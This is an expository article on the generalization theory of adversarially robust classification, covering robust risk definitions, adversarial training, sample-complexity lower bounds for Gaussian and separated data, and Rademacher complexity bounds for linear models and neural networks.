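# Generalization theory of adversarially robust learning

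## What does it mean for a classifier to generalize robustly?

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter. A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, such as whether a medical image shows an abnormality. A robust classifier must give the right label to an input and to every altered version the attacker may produce. Generalization theory for robust learning is the study of how well robustness on the training examples carries over to new examples, and how many training examples that takes.

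Researchers studied attacks on spam filters in the early 2000s. The field grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that small, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. One of their pictures, which also appears in the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), shows a school bus that the network labels an ostrich after a change too small for people to notice. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained classifier, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt its training data. The theory of robust learning discussed here concerns evasion, so it assumes that the training data are clean and that the attacker acts after training.

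Adversarial attacks can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits and reached 99.2% accuracy on new images. When they used a simple attack that shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

### Ordinary error and robust error

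The standard model of learning assumes an unknown probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, here −1 or +1. The learner receives a training sample S of n pairs drawn independently from P. The test error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new pair from P, and its training error is the fraction of pairs in S on which f is wrong. The learner usually searches a class F of classifiers, such as all neural networks with a given architecture, for one with low training error. This is called empirical risk minimization. Learning succeeds if the test error is also low.

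Robust learning adds a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. For images, U(x) is usually the set of all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a radius r, called an ℓ∞ ball. Other choices limit the number of changed pixels or the straight-line distance from x. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) requires only that U(x) never be empty.

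The robust risk of f is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed perturbation on which f is wrong:

R_U(f; P) = Pr [ f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The empirical robust risk, R_U(f; S), is the fraction of examples x in the training set S for which f misclassifies at least one point in U(x), the set of allowed perturbations of x. If U(x) contains only x itself, both the empirical robust risk and the population robust risk reduce to ordinary error.

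The robust generalization gap is the difference R_U(f; P) − R_U(f; S). When the gap is small, robust error on the training sample is close to robust error on new examples. Both errors can still be high, since a classifier that fails on 60% of examples in both places has no gap. A classifier generalizes robustly in the useful sense when its robust training error and its gap are both small. Reducing the training error can widen the gap, as in robust overfitting, where further training lowers the robust training error while the robust test error rises.

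### An example on the line

Suppose the inputs are real numbers and the threshold classifier at a answers +1 if x ≥ a and −1 otherwise. The sample has six points, with −3, −1 and −0.5 labeled −1, and 0.5, 1 and 3 labeled +1. The attacker may move a point by up to r = 1.2, so U(x) is the interval from x − 1.2 to x + 1.2. The threshold at 0 classifies all six points correctly when they are not moved, but the attacker can cause errors on four of them (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1) by moving them across 0.

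| x | Label | U(x) | Right at x? | Right on all of U(x)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −4.2 to −1.8 | yes | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −2.2 to 0.2 | yes | no |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1.7 to 0.7 | yes | no |
| 0.5 | +1 | −0.7 to 1.7 | yes | no |
| 1 | +1 | −0.2 to 2.2 | yes | no |
| 3 | +1 | 1.8 to 4.2 | yes | yes |

The ordinary training error is 0 and the robust training error is 4/6. For the same classifier, the robust error falls to 2/6 at r = 0.7 and to 0 at r = 0.4.

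Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, treat an attacked classifier as an unattacked one with a third output, "always wrong", which it gives wherever the original classifier predicts both labels within U(x). For a threshold at a, the "always wrong" zone runs from a − r to a + r. With a = 0 and r = 1.2, it contains four of the six points.

Moving the threshold to −0.8 lowers the robust error to 2/6, because the zone then runs from −2 to 0.4 and contains only −1 and −0.5. This adds one ordinary mistake, since −0.5 now lies on the wrong side. No classifier can have a robust error below 2/6 here. The intervals around −0.5 and 0.5 overlap, and any label a classifier gives in the overlap is wrong for one of the two points. The same holds for −1 and 1. The threshold with the lowest ordinary error is therefore different from the threshold with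 the lowest robust error.

### Which label counts at the altered point?

In the example, a classifier has to keep the original label throughout U(x), so it must still output +1 when the attacker moves 0.5 to −0.3. One may object that −0.3 is a negative point, and that a classifier that labels it negative is correct. Two definitions of robust error are in use because of this objection.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call two definitions of robust error "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". Here f is the classifier, c is the true labelling, and U(x) is the set of allowed alterations of x. The constant version counts an error at x if some z in U(x) has f(z) ≠ c(x), so f must predict the original label everywhere in U(x). The exact version counts an error if some z in U(x) has f(z) ≠ c(z), so f must predict the correct label at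 each altered point. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, list another definition from the literature that compares f(z) with the classifier's original prediction f(x), and so needs no true label.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true labelling on the line is the threshold at 0, with the same six points and r = 1.2.

| | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at −0.8 |
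|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0 | 1/6 |
| Robust error, original label must hold | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| Robust error, compared with the truth at the altered point | 0 | 4/6 |

The true function always has a robust risk of zero under the exact definition, but its risk can be high under the constant definition. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which label a string of bits by whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so an attacker who can flip a single bit gives the true function a robust risk of 1 when it is measured against itself. A less extreme example is the function that answers 1 when three given bits are all 1. On uniformly random strings, its constant-in-the-ball risk against one flip is 1/2, while the classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of only 1/8.

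To evaluate the exact definition on a training example, a learner must know the true label of every point in U(x), but the sample gives only the label of x. The exact definition is also much harder to satisfy over arbitrary distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no nontrivial class of functions on bit strings is learnable under the exact definition from a polynomial number of random examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. The constant definition needs only the labels in the sample, and it still makes sense when the labels are noisy and no true labelling exists.

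The two definitions agree when no allowed perturbation changes the true label, as Diochnos and colleagues point out. That assumption is reasonable for small pixel changes to photographs of boats and dogs, but less reasonable for handwritten digits, where a few strokes can turn a three into an eight. Most of the literature uses the constant definition, and from here on "robust risk" and "robust error" refer to it unless stated otherwise.

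### Robust empirical risk minimization and adversarial training

The natural learning rule for robust risk is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a classifier in F with the lowest robust error on the training sample. For the six points and r = 1.2, RERM would return a threshold such as −0.8, whereas ordinary empirical risk minimization would return a value between −0.5 and 0.5, such as 0.

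For a threshold one can find the worst point of U(x) by looking at the two ends of an interval. For a neural network, U(x) is a box with thousands of dimensions and nobody can check all of it. Adversarial training, the main practical defence, replaces the check with a search. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the computer treats each training image as follows:

1. It starts from a random point in the box around the image.
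2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a smooth penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label.
3. It moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the box if it has left it.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, it updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with the original label.

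Steps 1 to 3 make up an attack called projected gradient descent. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 repetitions with a step size of 0.01. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes RERM as the formalization of adversarial training, which is its role throughout the theory.

The match is approximate because training minimizes a smooth loss instead of the count of errors, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum over all weights. The search may also miss the worst perturbation, so the measured robust error is a lower bound on the true one. For example, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, with the same perturbation set for all three attacks.

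Mądry and colleagues found signs that the search works well. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but it cannot rule out an isolated bad point that gradients do not lead to.

### Counting the examples

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given error ε with a given confidence 1 − δ, whatever the distribution P. In the realizable setting, some classifier in F has zero robust risk, and the learner must reach robust risk at most ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the best robust risk in F. Robust realizability is a strong assumption, and it fails for the six points on the line as soon as r reaches 0.5, because the intervals around −0.5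 and 0.5 then touch. A proper learner must output a member of F, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members.

In the realizable setting, let F be a finite class of 1,000 classifiers. A classifier with robust risk above ε makes no robust errors on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that at least one such classifier in F makes no robust errors on the sample is therefore at most 1,000 · e^(−εn). For ε = 0.05, this bound falls below a failure probability of δ = 0.05 once n reaches 199. With that many examples, we can be 95% confident that any classifier with no robust errors on the sample has robust risk at most 0.05. The calculation for ordinary error is identical, so for finite classes this guarantee requires the same number of examples with or without an attacker.

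Infinite classes need another measure of size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on the line have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but for two points they can never label the left one +1 and the right one −1. Halfspaces, which label points by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, have VC dimension k + 1 in k dimensions. In the plane, a straight line can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it can't split any four points in every way. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

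In ordinary learning, the best learners for a class of VC dimension d need about (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one, and no learner can improve on this for all distributions by more than a constant factor. These bounds do not automatically carry over to robust learning. The VC dimension limits how many ways the class can label n points, but n perturbation sets may contain infinitely many points, so the number of different patterns of robust error can be much larger. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, recalls that RERM can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1. Bounds for robust learning also involve the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose outputs take every possible combination as the input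 point varies. For thresholds d* is 1, and for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class of functions is on the actual sample. Each of the n examples zᵢ gets a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, by a fair coin flip. The largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(zᵢ) over all functions h in the class measures how well the class can correlate with these signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over all coin flips. For functions that record errors as 0 or 1, it is 0 if the class has a single member and 1/2 if the class can produce every pattern of errors on the sample.

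Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state the resulting bound for robust error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

R_U(f; P) ≤ R_U(f; S) + 2 · Rad + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / 2n ),

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the class of robust error functions. They set beside it a typical result of the time: a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had about 96% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on new ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at 95% confidence the last term of the bound is under 0.02. If the measured accuracies are close to the true ones, Rad must then be at least about 0.23, nearly half of its largest possible value.

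## When does robust accuracy provably need more data?

The large robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 came from one training method, and another method might do better with the same images. A proof that robustness needs more data must show that every method fails to reach robust accuracy on a sample large enough for ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for one simple distribution. The theorems in this section cover only particular distributions or narrow families of them, so they do not conflict with the distribution-free rates of Montasser and Hanneke and of Shaeiri, which compare robust and ordinary learning on the hardest distribution for each.

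### Two Gaussian clouds

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, each input has d coordinates. (Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension d, so for them this matches the earlier use of d.) The positive class is centred at an unknown vector θ of length √d, such as one whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and the negative class is centred at −θ. Each example has a label y, chosen as +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and an input x = yθ + noise, where the noise is independent across coordinates and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The model allows σ up to a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate can therefore be far larger than the signal, and a classifier has to combine information from many coordinates.

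A linear classifier with weights w answers with the sign of ⟨w,x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. The score y⟨w,x⟩ is Gaussian with mean ⟨w,θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. The classifier errs when the score is negative, so

ordinary error = Φ( −⟨w,θ⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Suppose the learner sees one example and sets w = yx, which equals θ plus noise. Then ⟨w,θ⟩ is about d, since the noise changes it by only about σ√d. When σ is well above 1, the length of w is about σ√d, so the ratio inside Φ is about d/(σ · σ√d) = √d/σ². With σ = c·d^(1/4), this equals 1/c² in every dimension. For c = 0.65 it is 2.37, and the error is just under 1%.

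### What the attack takes away

Now let the attacker move each coordinate by up to r. The most damaging move shifts coordinate i by r against the sign of ywᵢ, which lowers the score by r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = r‖w‖₁. Hence

robust error = Φ( −(⟨w,θ⟩ − r‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

If the learner knew a θ with coordinates ±1, the attack would have little effect, because ‖θ‖₁ would be d and the score would keep a mean of (1 − r)d. With w = yx, however, the noise in w adds about 0.8σd to ‖w‖₁, so the attack cancels the whole mean d once r exceeds about 1.25/σ. This threshold shrinks as d^(−1/4).

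The noise in w does little harm to ordinary accuracy because its coordinates have random signs, so their products with a new input mostly cancel. The attacker knows w and can align every shift with the noise, so the products add up. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, identify this product of noise and attack as the term that determines the sample size.

With n examples, the learner reduces the noise by averaging the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which leaves a standard deviation of σ/√n per coordinate. The attack then lowers the margin by about 0.8rσd/√n, which is less than d only if n is greater than about 0.64r²σ². Since σ² is of order √d, n must be of order r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this order is also enough. For r between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging a constant times r²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. For smaller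 r, one example is still enough.

### Why no learner can do much better

The calculation above covers one learner. The lower bound covers all of them, and its proof takes four steps:

1. Let each coordinate of θ come from a standard normal distribution, so that θ has length about √d.
2. Given n examples, Bayes' rule yields a Gaussian distribution for θ, centred at a vector m, which is n/(σ² + n) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ. For anyone who knows only the sample, a new positive input follows a Gaussian centred at m, and a new negative input follows a Gaussian centred at −m with the same spread.
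3. If no coordinate of m is larger than r in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at 0.
4. No classifier can separate two identical distributions, so every classifier errs on half of the inputs on average.

The coordinates of m have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore stays within its limit r while n is small compared with r²σ²/ln d. In the final form of the result, σ is of order d^(1/4), and every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if n is at most a constant times r²√d/log d. A classifier that always gives the same answer has error 1/2, so with this few samples a learner can do only slightly better than ignoring the data.

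The argument assumes only that the classifier depends on the sample, so the bound applies to neural networks as well as linear rules, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker needs just one shift per class, the same for all inputs and classifiers. The bound would therefore also hold without an attacker if the class centres drifted by up to r between training and use.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log d because the proof requires the shift to fit within r in every coordinate at once. A more important limitation is that the lower bound averages over θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with prior knowledge of θ could do better than this bound, and that real images may have less noise than the model assumes.

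### The numbers for a small photograph

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours, so d = 3,072, √d is about 55 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4. With the explicit constants of Schmidt and colleagues, 64r²√d examples suffice if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, or 0.23. For r = 1/4, this is 222 examples, while the lower bound, r²σ²/(8 ln d), is about 0.00005 examples at σ = 0.23. Neither number is informative, because the noise in each coordinate is then so much smaller than a signal of size 1 that a single example is enough for robust accuracy even at r = 1/4.

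The table shows the averaging learner's errors on a typical sample, calculated from the error formulas at a higher noise level, σ = 4.8, for a θ with coordinates ±1. This σ is close to the largest value at which one example still gives 1% ordinary error.

| Examples | Ordinary error | Robust error, r = 0.25 | Robust error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48% | 99% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 17% | 91% |
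| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 14 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.8% |

To get below 1% error, the learner needs one example without an attack, five against r = 0.25 and 14 against r = 0.5. For a 512 × 512 colour image, with σ raised in proportion to d^(1/4), it needs 25 examples instead of five against r = 0.25, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The lower bound for arbitrary learners reaches one example only at around 28 million coordinates. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows with dimension, but it cannot be used to estimate how many photographs a robust network needs.

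Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, extended the analysis to attacks measured in any ℓp norm and found the best possible rate for the excess risk, meaning the robust risk above that of the best classifier. For the hardest Gaussian pair, the excess risk falls as e^(−s²/8) · d/n, up to lower-order terms in the exponent, where s is a signal-to-noise ratio that accounts for the attack. An efficient algorithm achieves this rate. An attack lowers s, so the factor multiplying d/n grows. Suppose the class centres lie four standard deviations from the boundary and the attack reduces that distance to three. The lowest possible error rises from 0.003% to 0.13%, a factor of about 40, and the excess risk rises by a factor of the same order.

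### A nonlinearity that removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues compare the Gaussian model with a second one in which every coordinate of x is +1 or −1. The class pattern θ is a string of such signs, and each coordinate xᵢ equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. One example is again enough for 1% ordinary error if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072, τ = 0.17 is enough, so each coordinate matches its class pattern about two times in three.

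Robust accuracy is hard for linear classifiers here, as it is in the Gaussian model. For r below 3τ, a linear classifier's robust error stays near 50% until n reaches the order of r²d/log d, which is √d up to a logarithmic factor because the relevant r is of order d^(−1/4). For r above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data is available.

Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying removes the need for more data. An attacker who moves a coordinate by less than 1 can't change its sign, so rounding restores the original input. After rounding, the linear classifier learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1% for every r below 1. Without an attacker, this model and the Gaussian model are equally easy to learn, but their robust sample sizes differ by a factor of order √d. No such preprocessing works in the Gaussian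 model, because the lower bound there applies to nonlinear classifiers too.

### Experiments on images

Xiong and colleagues observe that most formal work on data and robustness uses simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions, as both of these models do. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also measured how robust accuracy depends on sample size in three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images).

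They trained convolutional networks on nested, class-balanced random subsets of increasing size. For adversarial training they used projected gradient descent with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets, and they tested every network with a 20-step attack. For each subset size and attack radius, they reported the best result over all training radii and network sizes.

On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took significantly more training examples with an attacker than without one. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show accuracy levelling off, ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy. On the full MNIST training set, the networks reached about 90% robust accuracy, with a small gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy was only 47%, although ordinary test accuracy was about 87%.

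They also tested the rounding idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, by replacing the first layer with two fixed filters that output max(0, x − r) and max(0, x − (1 − r)) for a pixel value x between 0 and 1. A black pixel that an attacker brightens by up to r still gives 0 in both filters. This change significantly reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy and brought the network close to the best published robustness at r = 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

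The MNIST result is good evidence that part of the data requirement depends on the learner, since the original network could have learned the same filters but needed more examples to do so. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because these experiments try only one family of learners, so they cannot show whether the images contain too little information or adversarial training is weak.

### Classes with a clear space between them

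Many real classes do not overlap, unlike Gaussian clouds. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, ask whether robust learning still needs more data than ordinary learning when some linear classifier has zero robust risk at radius r. The best robust error and the best ordinary error are then both zero, whereas the need for extra data in the Gaussian results of Dan and colleagues depends on the best robust error being higher.

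Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure difficulty by the aspect ratio ρ, the diameter of the data divided by the margin (the distance from the data to the best separating boundary). The classical maximum-margin algorithm, which picks the boundary farthest from the data, has an expected ordinary error of order ρ²/n, whatever the dimension d. They prove that robust learning can be slower. For any ρ above 20, any learner and any n, there is a distribution with aspect ratio at most ρ on which the learner's expected robust error is of order at least d/n. This holds for attacks in every ℓp norm with p > 1.

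In the hard distributions, exactly one linear classifier is robust at radius r, and its boundary just fits between the two classes after each has expanded by r. To find it, the learner has to see examples near the edges of both classes, and it needs more of them as d grows. By contrast, any boundary between the original classes gives perfect ordinary accuracy, and a large margin makes such a boundary easy to find.

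Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal had already shown that the VC dimension of linear classifiers remains d + 1 under attack, which also implies a worst-case robust error of order d/n. But the distributions behind that bound can be equally hard for ordinary learning, whereas the new distributions are easy to learn without an attacker. The gap appears only when d is large compared with ρ², which is above 400 because ρ exceeds 20. For d = 3,072, the two rates differ by a factor of less than 8, ignoring constants, which may matter more than this factor.

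The difficulty disappears if the classes are farther apart than the attack requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron, a classical algorithm that starts from w = 0 and corrects w after each mistake. For each training example (x, y) their version does the following:

1. It finds the point z within distance r of x on which the current w does worst. For an ℓ∞ attack this is x − y·r·sign(w).
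2. If w misclassifies z, it adds yz to w.

The expected robust error is of order ρ_r²/n, with no explicit dependence on the dimension, where ρ_r is the aspect ratio of the two classes after each has expanded by r. As the gap between the expanded classes shrinks to zero, ρ_r goes to infinity and the guarantee becomes vacuous. The d/n lower bound applies in this regime.

### When extra data widens the gap

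Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, give distributions for which the gap between robustly trained and ordinary models grows with more training data, though one would expect it to shrink. They define the gap as the robustly trained model's loss on unaltered test data minus the ordinary model's loss on the same data. This differs from the robust generalization gap.

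In this example, the classes are Gaussian, the loss is the linear function −y⟨w,x⟩, and each weight is limited to the range from −W to W. With this loss, each coordinate can be treated separately. Let μ > 0 be the true mean of yx in one coordinate and a its average over the training sample. Ordinary training sets the weight to W or −W according to the sign of a. Robust training does the same if |a| exceeds the attack radius r. Otherwise it sets the weight to 0, because the attack would raise the training loss by at least as much as a nonzero weight would lower it.

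If r is greater than μ, the value of a gets closer to μ as the sample grows, and the robust model becomes more likely to drop a coordinate that the ordinary model uses. The gap therefore grows with every additional example towards a positive limit. If r is less than μ, the gap grows at first but eventually closes, because both models end up with the weight W. The growth lasts for on the order of (σ/μ)² · log(1/(1 − r/μ)) examples, which becomes arbitrarily large as r approaches μ. With σ = 2μ and r = 0.9μ, the gap grows until the sample has at least 18 examples.

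*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) examines the test loss of the robust model, without comparing it to an ordinary model, and distinguishes three regimes. More data always reduces the loss when the attacker is weak. When the attacker is strong, more data increases the loss, except perhaps in a short initial stage. At intermediate strengths, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the sample grows.

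These results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. The linear loss rewards large scores without limit instead of counting errors, so it can rise without accuracy falling. In the strong-attacker regime, if every coordinate has the same mean μ and r is at least μ, the attacker can move both class centres to the origin, and no classifier can have a robust error below 1/2. Robust training then reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, even though no amount of data could make the model robust.

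## How does Rademacher complexity change when the loss is worst-case?

Unlike the Gaussian and separated-data results, bounds based on Rademacher complexity hold for any distribution, because this measure depends only on the class of classifiers and the sample. In 2018 Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh, and independently Yin and colleagues, applied the same measure to the losses after the attack. With the same random signs σᵢ as before, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is

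The adversarial Rademacher complexity, Rad_adv, is the average over random signs σ of the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · max { ℓ(f(z), yᵢ) : z in U(xᵢ) }.

The generalization bound for robust error given earlier also holds for any worst-case loss between 0 and 1. A convenient choice is the ramp loss. Suppose that f gives a real-valued score and its sign is the predicted label, so that the margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The ramp loss is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin γ, and stays there. The attacker maximizes this loss by making the margin as small as possible. The slope of the ramp is at most 1/γ, so by a standard lemma the losses have at most 1/γ times the complexity of the margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F then satisfies

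robust error ≤ (share of training examples with worst margin at most γ) + (2/γ) · Rad(worst margins) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / 2n ).

### The linear case

Let x have d coordinates, and let the class contain all functions f(x) = ⟨w,x⟩ with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where ‖w‖_p is the p-th root of Σ|wᵢ|^p. This limits the sum of the absolute weights for p = 1, the length of w for p = 2, and the largest absolute weight for p = ∞. An attacker who moves each coordinate by up to r can lower the margin to y⟨w,x⟩ − r‖w‖₁, as in the Gaussian model.

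Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, give a short proof of how much this raises the complexity:

1. Let u = (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = (1/n) Σ σᵢ. The complexity of the worst margins is the average, over the random signs, of the maximum over w of ⟨w,u⟩ − r·v·‖w‖₁.
2. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The average maximum of ⟨w,u⟩ is the ordinary complexity, so the attack adds at most the average maximum of −r·v·‖w‖₁.
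3. If v is positive, the best choice is w = 0 and the attack adds nothing. If v is negative, the best choice is the w with the largest ‖w‖₁. That value is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and a vector whose weights all have the same size reaches it.
4. The average of |v| is at most 1/√n, and negative values of v contribute half of it.

Therefore

Rad(worst margins) ≤ Rad(ordinary margins) + r·W·d^(1/q) / (2√n).

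Symmetry gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. Flipping all the signs σᵢ does not change their distribution, so replacing −r·v·‖w‖₁ with +r·v·‖w‖₁ in step 1 leaves the average unchanged. Averaging the two versions cancels the attack term, which proves that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary one. A similar step cancels ⟨w,u⟩ and shows that the complexity under attack is also at least r·W·d^(1/q)/(2√(2n)).

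The table gives the upper bound on the attack's contribution for n = 1,000, W = 1 and r = 0.1.

| Coordinates d | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.0016 | 0.022 | 0.31 |
| 784 | 0.0016 | 0.044 | 1.24 |
| 3,136 | 0.0016 | 0.089 | 4.96 |

For p = 2 the ordinary complexity is at most W·B/√n, where B is the length of the longest input. For B = 9, roughly the length of an MNIST digit, this is 0.28. The attack adds about 16% at 784 coordinates and 31% at 3,136. A bound based on VC dimension would not reflect this increase, because the attack leaves the VC dimension of linear classifiers unchanged.

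The factor √d disappears for p = 1, but a limit on ‖w‖₁ is much stricter than the same limit on ‖w‖₂. A vector with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and equal weights has ‖w‖₁ = √d, so a class that contains it needs W = √d, and the factor returns. The constraint helps when a few coordinates are enough to classify well, but not in the Gaussian model with a ±1 pattern, where every coordinate carries the same amount of signal.

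The factor √d for p = 2 also holds only if inputs keep the same length as d grows, but a photograph with more pixels is a longer vector. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the length is 0.5√d, and the ordinary complexity grows at the same rate as the attack term. An attack with r = 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, then adds about 3% to the ordinary complexity at any resolution.

Yin and colleagues tested the linear predictions on random samples of 1,000 MNIST images. They made versions with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, keeping the Euclidean length of every image the same, and the robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels. To enlarge an image, they replaced each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of pixels half as bright, while the attacker's radius stayed fixed. The attack was therefore stronger relative to the pixel values in larger images. The formula describes this situation, but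 it is not what happens when a camera has a higher resolution. In a second test, a penalty on ‖w‖₁ reduced the gap, as did the same kind of penalty for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST.

Awasthi and colleagues cover attacks measured in any ℓs norm. The factor d^(1/q) becomes the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/s − 1/p), which does not depend on d when 1/s + 1/p ≥ 1. For ℓ2 attacks, bounding the ℓ2 norm of w is enough to remove the dependence. For ℓ∞ attacks, only an ℓ1 bound removes it.

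### Why networks are harder

A neural network with L layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a simple function such as max(0, t) to each coordinate, and repeats this for each layer, usually without the simple function at the end. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For networks in which the product of the spectral norms is at most s, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the worst margins under an ℓ∞ attack is at least a constant times

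s · ( ‖X‖_F / n + r·√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared input coordinates in the sample. The term r√(d/n) is the linear one for p = 2. It carries over because a network can compute any linear function: max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t.

A lower bound on the complexity implies that some network in the class has a gap of about this size, but the trained network's gap may be much smaller. For some other classes, the largest gap does not shrink as the sample grows.

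Upper bounds are harder to prove because nobody has a formula for the worst perturbation of a deep network. Early work replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate that doesn't require maximizing over perturbations. Khim and Loh used the loss of a second network, built from the first by a tree-shaped decomposition. Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, an optimization problem that a computer can solve efficiently and whose optimal value is never below the true worst case. For networks with one hidden layer, their bound has no explicit polynomial dependence on the dimension if the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights is bounded.

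A surrogate that is never below the true loss gives a valid bound on robust test error, but not on the robust generalization gap. Suppose the robust training error is 4%, the surrogate's training loss is 60% and the complexity term is 5 points. The theorem then guarantees a robust test error of at most 65%, so the gap could be as large as 61 points. Of these, 56 are the difference between the surrogate's training loss and the robust training error, which the complexity term does not measure. The loss after a one-step attack is another surrogate, but it is never above the true worst-case loss, so a bound on it doesn't limit robust test error.

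### Bounds on the true worst-case loss

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the true worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound has an extra factor of about √(d·m) compared with the linear bound, where d is the input dimension and m is the number of hidden units. With d = 3,072 and m = 512, this factor is about 2,400 including its constant. Since the bound falls as 1/√n, offsetting the factor would take more than five million times as many examples. They also give a bound without this factor for max(0, t) units. That bound depends on how many patterns of active and inactive units the attacked sample can produce.

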